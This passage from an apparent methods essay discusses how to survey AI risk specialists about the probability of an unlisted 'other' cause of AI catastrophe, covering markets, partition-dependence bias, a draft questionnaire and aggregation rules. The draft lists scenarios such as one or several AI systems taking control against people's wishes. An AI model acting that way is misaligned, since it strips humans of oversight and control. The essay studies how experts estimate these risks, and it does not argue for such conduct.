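The splitting rule fixes only the starting prices. Trading could later push "other" back up to 25p, just as a survey residual can rise again after a discovery, but anyone attributing the rise to the discovery would have to rule out other news from the same period.

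A market on extinction has a more basic problem, since nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks for probabilities instead of running a betting market. Hadshar quotes two Metaculus estimates for comparison with the tournament: 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and 1.9% for extinction from AI by then. Each figure covers only one cause, so neither contains a residual. We also can't combine them with the tournament's totals, because the 1.9% for AI alone is almost twice the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes.

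The tournament handled the payment problem with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. This avoids waiting until 2100, but it is poorly suited to the residual. A participant who knew of a danger that nobody else had considered would gain nothing by it, because the other participants' forecasts would not reflect it. Karger and colleagues also found that people strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated others' long-range AI forecasts, which would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

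Markets would work better for smaller disasters, after which people could still determine the cause and pay the winners. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven incident would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Traders could bet on the cause of the first such incident and get a refund if none occurs. Prices would then be conditional on an incident, like the answers to the 2020 survey. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. If incidents kept having causes that the market hadn't listed, traders would have a reason to raise the price of "other" in later markets. The same record would be weaker evidence about extinction, since an error that shuts down a power grid may have little in common with whatever could kill everyone.

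## Designing a catch-all option that can be compared over time

Asking people directly is still worthwhile because subtraction, open answers and markets can't yet provide a residual for AI scenarios that can be tracked from year to year. Repeating the 2020 question word for word would not be enough, because its single box mixed several kinds of answer and "other" would cover less as soon as researchers added a scenario to the list.

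Designing a repeatable question takes six steps. Some are established practice, and the rest are new proposals that nobody appears to have tried on AI risk specialists.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the event that respondents must assume | People imagine different catastrophes | Established practice, with a new definition |
| Make each person's answers total 100, and report means | Totals above 100, and medians that don't add up | Established practice |
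| Divide "other" into three parts | One number hides different kinds of answer | New proposal, close to Ord's separate rows |
| Keep the first list as a permanent top level | Longer lists narrow "other" | New proposal |
| File new scenarios by a rule written in advance | Researchers could change the trend by changing the filing | New proposal |
| Re-interview some of the same people | A new sample may simply hold different views | Established practice |

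### The event and the total

The 2020 definition included catastrophes that a well-designed AI system would have prevented, and some respondents may not have noticed this. The draft below leaves those cases out. This means new results can't be compared directly with the 2020 results, but a survey with clearer options would not be closely comparable anyway.

The draft also sets no deadline. If the catastrophe had to happen by 2100, each new survey wave would cover fewer years, which would favour fast scenarios over slow ones.

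The survey should also ask for the overall probability of a catastrophe. The invented respondent's share for "other" rose from 25% to 31.25% when engineers learned to prevent one form of misalignment. If her overall probability of catastrophe fell from 10% to 8% at the same time, her absolute probability for "other" stayed at 2.5%. Someone who saw only the shares would think she had become more worried about unknown scenarios.

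Experimenters usually tell people that their answers must total 100%. Without this instruction, totals tend to exceed 100%, as Teigen showed in a 1974 experiment. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, suggests that people then judge separately whether each possibility will happen or not. If so, any tendency to assign equal shares would pull each answer toward 50%, however long the list.

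In the simple model of partition dependence, someone with a pull of 0.3 who judged six options this way would give answers totalling 160%. The 2020 means totalled 103% to 112%. If this habit alone caused the excess over 100%, between 5% and 20% of respondents had it.

An online form can require the probabilities to add up to 100% before respondents continue. The one-hour rule would then have to be dropped, since nobody could leave a box blank. People who have hardly thought about war would have to guess, and their guesses may tend toward equal probabilities for all the options. If respondents also rated their familiarity with each option, researchers could check whether excluding those with low familiarity changes the averages.

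Comparing waves requires adding options together, so it has to use means, although these are sensitive to extreme answers. In a group of 75, one person who changes "other" from 25 to 100 raises the mean by one point. Researchers should therefore also publish the quartiles and, with permission, anonymous individual answers.

### A draft of the question

The first page could read as follows.

> Assume that AI causes an existential catastrophe at some time in the future. This means human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have held. Count only catastrophes that would not have happened without the development or use of AI. Do not count the loss of benefits from AI that nobody built.
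>
> Divide 100 points among the causes below to show how likely you think each one is. If a catastrophe fits more than one description, count it under the first that fits.
>
> 1. **War.** AI brings about a war between humans or makes one worse, and the war leads to the catastrophe.
> 2. **Misuse.** Outside such a war, a person or group deliberately uses AI to do great harm or seize power, and this leads to the catastrophe.
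> 3. **Takeover by one AI system.** A single system takes control against people's wishes, whether quickly or slowly.
> 4. **Takeover by several AI systems.** Several systems take control against people's wishes, whether or not they cooperate.
> 5. **Gradual loss of influence.** People lose control over their future little by little, without a takeover.
> 6. **Other.** Something else causes the catastrophe, including anything you cannot describe.

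These options are similar to the 2020 list but fix some of its gaps. They now cover a takeover by one system that lasts thirty years, and a war in which both sides lose control of their AI systems counts only as war.

The next page would ask about "other" alone.

> Divide the points you gave to "other" among these three groups.
>
> (a) Causes you could describe now in a few sentences.
>
> (b) Cases you can picture but could not place with confidence.
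>
> (c) Causes you cannot describe, whether or not somebody else could.
>
> Please describe each cause you counted under (a) and say how many points you gave it. Leave out any detail that would be dangerous to publish.

Group (b) is for borderline cases. At least a few of the "other" scenarios that respondents described in 2020 were variations on listed ones. If respondents assign many points to (b), the definitions need revising.

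The answers to (c) measure the probability that each respondent assigns to causes they have not foreseen. Respondents could not reliably answer a question about "causes that nobody has described", because they cannot know what their colleagues have in unpublished drafts. Researchers therefore have to compare the descriptions under (a) to see what the field as a whole knows.

The three groups need their own page because extra boxes on the first page would inflate the residual. With eight boxes, three of them for kinds of "other", an equal split would give the residual three-eighths of the total instead of one-sixth. A pull of 0.3 toward equal shares would then add about 6 points to the residual without any change in belief. The second page has the same problem to a lesser degree. A respondent who gave "other" 20 points and has no unforeseen causes in mind might still put 2 of those points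 under (c), so very low answers to (c) mean little.

The order of the questions and whether they share a page can also affect the amount of bias, as *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) found with experts who gave probabilities online or in workbooks rather than in interviews. The experts' earlier answers also influenced their later ones, and careful questionnaire design did not remove the problem. Researchers should therefore keep the same pages in the same order in every wave. Shuffling options is a common precaution against order effects, but researchers can't shuffle the six causes because respondents have to use the first description that fits.

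### The permanent list and the filing rule

Later waves of the survey can list new scenarios as separate options, but the survey must also permanently assign each one to one of the original six options. The original "other" then keeps its meaning, as it does under the splitting rule in a prediction market.

Before each wave, two people would independently compare every new scenario with the six descriptions, in order, and stop at the first that fits. An AI-enabled coup would go under misuse, even if AI systems later turned on the plotters. Gradual disempowerment would go under gradual loss of influence. If the two people disagreed, researchers would publish the results using each classification.

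The rule will sometimes give odd results. For example, it counts an AI takeover that begins during a border war as war, although few specialists would describe it that way. The list will also age, and by 2045 some of its categories may be obsolete. Researchers could then publish an updated list alongside it, but they would lose the trend if they replaced the old one.

### A two-wave example

Suppose respondents in the first wave assign "other" a mean probability of 25%. Five years later, researchers add two scenarios to the list. The first fits none of the original five descriptions, and the second is a new form of misuse.

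| Mean answer (%) | First wave | Second wave, as asked | Second wave, on the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Misuse | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| Takeover by one AI system | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Takeover by several AI systems | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Gradual loss of influence | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| New form of misuse | not listed | 6 | under misuse |
| New scenario outside the first list | not listed | 9 | under "other" |
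| "Other" | 25 | 18 | 27 |

Measured against the first list, "other" rises by 2 points, from 25% to 27%, because that list would have left the 9-point scenario under "other" with the remaining 18%. Comparing 25% directly with 18% would wrongly show a 7-point fall. The new form of misuse doesn't affect the comparison because it was never part of "other".

The result depends heavily on which category the scenario is filed under. If it belonged under misuse, the comparable residual would be 18%, and the 2-point rise would become a 7-point fall. This is the main reason to choose the category before anyone sees the answers.

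The rise may also come from the format. The second-wave questionnaire has eight boxes, two of which cover what was "other" in the first wave. Equal shares would give those two boxes 25% in total, compared with 16.7% for the single box in the first wave. If the pull toward equal shares is 0.3, the considered belief behind the first answer is 28.6% and the belief behind the second is 27.9%, so the residual has fallen slightly. The two beliefs are equal at a pull of 0.24, and with any stronger pull the reported rise reflects a fall in considered belief.

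Chance could also produce a change of this size. Suppose individual answers for "other" have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible given the spread in 2020. With 75 different people in each wave, the change has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the same 75 people answer twice and their answers correlate at 0.7, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points, which is still too wide to establish a rise of 2 points.

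Re-interviewing people also lets researchers look up what each person described under (a) in the first wave. If most of the new scenario's 9 points come from people who had already described it, the field has mainly published something it knew. If nearly all the points come from people who had never mentioned it, discovery is a better explanation.

Panels lose members, however, and people may leave AI safety work because they have stopped worrying about AI. Those who stay may remember their old answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Surveys should therefore include some newcomers in each wave and report their results separately.

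### A randomized test of the list

Instead of guessing the strength of the pull, researchers can measure it. They would assign respondents at random to a list of six options or to one of eleven, which splits each of the five named causes in two. "Other" covers the same ground on both lists, and random assignment makes the average belief about it roughly equal in the two groups. In the simple model, that belief adds the same amount to both reported residuals. Subtracting one from the other removes it, so the strength of the pull is

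w = (R₆ − R₁₁) / (1/6 − 1/11)

where R₆ and R₁₁ are the residuals reported on the short and long lists. If the short list gives 25% and the long one 21.2%, w is 0.038/0.0758, or about 0.5.

Randomly assigning different question wordings is an established survey method, but this test needs more people than the field may have. With 75 respondents split between the lists and a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate of w would be 0.5 ± 1.2, which is too imprecise to be useful. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.8 points would require about 430 people per list. The 2020 survey invited 135 people in total.

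If each person answered both lists some weeks apart, about 130 people would be enough, assuming the same correlation of 0.7. However, people might copy their earlier answers, which would hide the effect. Researchers could instead test AI researchers in general, who far outnumber the specialists. But Fox and Clemen found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that the pull weakens as people know more about the subject, so a value measured on the larger group would probably be too high for specialists.

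A third list would test the model. If w is 0.5 and the considered belief is 33.3%, respondents should give "other" 19.8% when each named cause is split into three, making 16 options in total. A result of 12% would mean that something besides equal shares was affecting their answers, perhaps the neglect of unnamed causes seen in the car experiments.

There is reason to doubt that one value of w will suit every list. Suleymanov analysed an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues (2017) in which people estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. Some formats listed all eleven possible results, and others grouped them. In his model, a person with belief P(A) reports

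P(A)^λ / (sum of P^λ over all the options shown)

so λ = 1 means no distortion and λ = 0 means equal shares, the reverse of w. The value that best fitted all the formats was 0.69 for 308 Berkeley students and 0.23 for 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh.

For the students, however, the best value of λ varied greatly with the grouping. When the options were zero to four heads, exactly five, and six to ten, λ was 0.05. The true probabilities are about 38%, 25% and 38%, but the students' average answers were close to a third each. With five groups, λ was 2.17, so the students exaggerated the differences between the options instead of flattening them. A correction measured on lists of six and eleven options might therefore be wrong for a list of eight.

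A safer use of random assignment is to show half of the second-wave respondents the original six options and the other half the updated list. In the two-wave example, the updated list gave a comparable residual of 27%. If the original list gave 22%, the 5-point gap would come from the format or from chance. The car experiments suggest that people underrate causes they don't see listed, so 22% is probably too low. Giving part of the old "other" its own box probably makes 27% too high. A range of 22% to 27% would be less precise than a corrected figure but would rest on fewer assumptions.

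### Interior additivity

In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), Clemen and Ulu proposed a correction that doesn't need a second group of respondents. Like the simple model, theirs mixes a person's underlying belief with an equal share for each option. The correction uses a property they call interior additivity, which is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions.

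A yes-or-no question has two options, so the equal share is always 50%. Every answer therefore includes the same amount, w/2, and subtracting one answer from another removes it. The table shows how the invented respondent would answer with a pull of 0.4.

| "How likely is it that the cause was ..." | Belief (%) | Answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| War | 10 | 26 |
| Misuse | 15 | 29 |
| War or misuse | 25 | 35 |
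| War or something not on the list | 35 | 41 |
| War or misalignment | 60 | 56 |

Subtracting her answer for war (26%) from her answer for "war or something not on the list" (41%) leaves 15 points for "other". The same method gives 30 points for misalignment, 9 for misuse and 6 for war. The four figures add up to 60 instead of 100, so the pull was 0.4. Dividing each by 0.6 gives back her beliefs, including 25% for "other".

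Rounding can substantially change the differences between rough answers, though. If she rounded every answer to the nearest ten, with 35 becoming 40, her corrected residual would be 17% instead of 25%. "War or something not on the list" is also a strange thing to ask about. Asking five overlapping questions in a row could also cause the carryover that Prava and colleagues found.

Clemen and Ulu developed the method for quantities on a continuous scale, such as next year's rainfall, and say their evidence that it works is preliminary. Prava and colleagues estimated several biases at once, including carryover, from two sets of expert answers. Nobody seems to have applied either method to a catch-all option whose contents cannot be listed.

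Suleymanov's alternative needs only one yes-or-no question for each option. He assumes that λ is the same for all of these questions, then finds the value at which the corrected probabilities total 100%, which was about 0.70 for the coin data. The recovered beliefs were close to the true probabilities, except that the students overestimated the probability of five heads and of the most extreme results, as other research had already found. The recovered beliefs also predicted the students' answers in the grouped formats better than the true probabilities did.

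This is encouraging, but the coin questions all had equally precise descriptions. In an AI survey, a vague "other" could easily have a different λ from "war", and the correction would then fail for "other", the option it was meant to help with.

### Specialists who divide the possibilities differently

Some specialists will dislike any fixed list. Bordley (2009) argues in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* that forcing experts to divide the possibilities in the same way can make their answers less informative, and develops a way to combine probabilities from experts who divide them differently.

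Answers are easy to combine when a specialist's categories are broader than the list's. Suppose one specialist gives 50% to misalignment, 15% to misuse, 10% to war and 25% to "other", and another gives 40% to misalignment, 40% to deliberate human action and 20% to anything else. Misuse and war together make up deliberate human action, so the averages are 45% for misalignment, 32.5% for deliberate action and 22.5% for the residual. Researchers can calculate the residual without dividing the second specialist's 40% between misuse and war. To estimate war alone, they would have to split that 40% using the first specialist's ratio of misuse to war, which the second may not share.

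Some partitions cut across the permanent list. A specialist might divide all catastrophes into sudden ones, at 30%, and gradual ones, at 70%, which leaves no residual. Researchers can still calculate one by asking her what share of each category the permanent list would miss. If she answers 10% for sudden catastrophes and 30% for gradual ones, her residual is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30%, or 24%. This method requires an extra question for every category of every unusual partition, so it suits interviews better than mass surveys.

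The method of averaging also matters. The decision theorist Franz Dietrich describes linear and geometric rules as the two most prominent ways to combine several people's probabilities. A linear rule takes an ordinary average, or one that gives some people more weight. A geometric rule takes the geometric mean of each option's probabilities, then scales the results to total 100%.

*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* shows that averaging the logarithms of odds, which amounts to the geometric rule, can give different answers when the same outcomes are grouped differently. Suppose one specialist gives misalignment 80%, misuse 10% and "other" 10%, and a second gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The geometric rule makes the combined "other" 15%. If misalignment and misuse are merged into one option, both specialists give that option 90% and "other" 10%, so the combined "other" is 10%. An ordinary average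 gives "other" 10% with either grouping. Since the permanent list depends on regrouping, ordinary averages are the better choice, despite their sensitivity to extreme answers.

### A forecast that somebody can score

No one will ever mark the residual right or wrong while people can still read the results. A companion question could ask for something that time will settle:

> Five years from now, what share of the prominent scenarios for an AI-caused existential catastrophe will be absent from today's list?

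A rough calculation for past years shows what this new proposal would involve. If a 2016 list had contained only "Superintelligence", four of the five scenarios on the 2020 list, or 80%, would have been absent from it. Suppose that after 2020 those five stayed prominent and gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups joined them. If both count as absent from the 2020 list, the share is two out of seven, or 29%. It falls to 14% if coups belong under Misuse, and to zero if gradual disempowerment also belongs under Part 1 of "What failure looks like".

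Someone has to define "prominent" and "absent" before the forecasts come in. They could use the filing rule for the second term and count a scenario as absent if it fits none of the five named causes. But broad headings would leave few scenarios absent, so researchers might prefer to score the forecast against a detailed list of that year's threat models.

A test of prominence could build on AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which lists people who have discussed each argument favourably, with dates. For example, it lists Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom under the argument that AI systems with bad goals will outcompete humans. A scenario might count as prominent if at least five people from three organisations had argued for it in public during the previous two years. These thresholds are arbitrary, but judges could apply them without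 deciding which scenarios deserve attention.

The judges should not be the people who wrote the list, since they would look better if it turned out to be complete. Forecasters also have a conflict of interest, because someone who predicted 40% could make that outcome more likely by promoting new scenarios or renaming old ones. A reasonable arrangement would be three judges from different organisations who made no forecast and have not seen anyone else's. One group could draw up the new list of prominent scenarios and another could compare it with the old one, so that nobody could adjust both the new list and the comparison. This work would have to be done five years after the survey, when the original funding has probably run out.

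Each forecast is scored with a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If 3 of 12 prominent scenarios turn out to be absent, the outcome is 25%. A forecast of 20% has a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025, and a forecast of 60% has a penalty of 0.35², or 0.1225. Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by giving the share they expect.

A good score would show that a specialist can predict how fast the field's ideas will change. It would be weaker evidence of how probable the new scenarios are, because a popular book can make a scenario prominent even if specialists give it a 1% probability. A danger that nobody has thought of after five years would not affect the score.

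Researchers could make the forecast more comparable to the "other" probability by asking respondents what mean probability the next wave will give to newly listed scenarios that fall outside the first list. In the two-wave example, the correct answer would be 9%. The next survey's results would mostly determine the answer, and judges would only have to classify the scenarios. If a specialist gave "other" 25% but forecast only 1% for such new scenarios, she might expect the missing causes to stay hidden for more than five years, or she might have put most of the 25 points on "other" for reasons unrelated to discovery.
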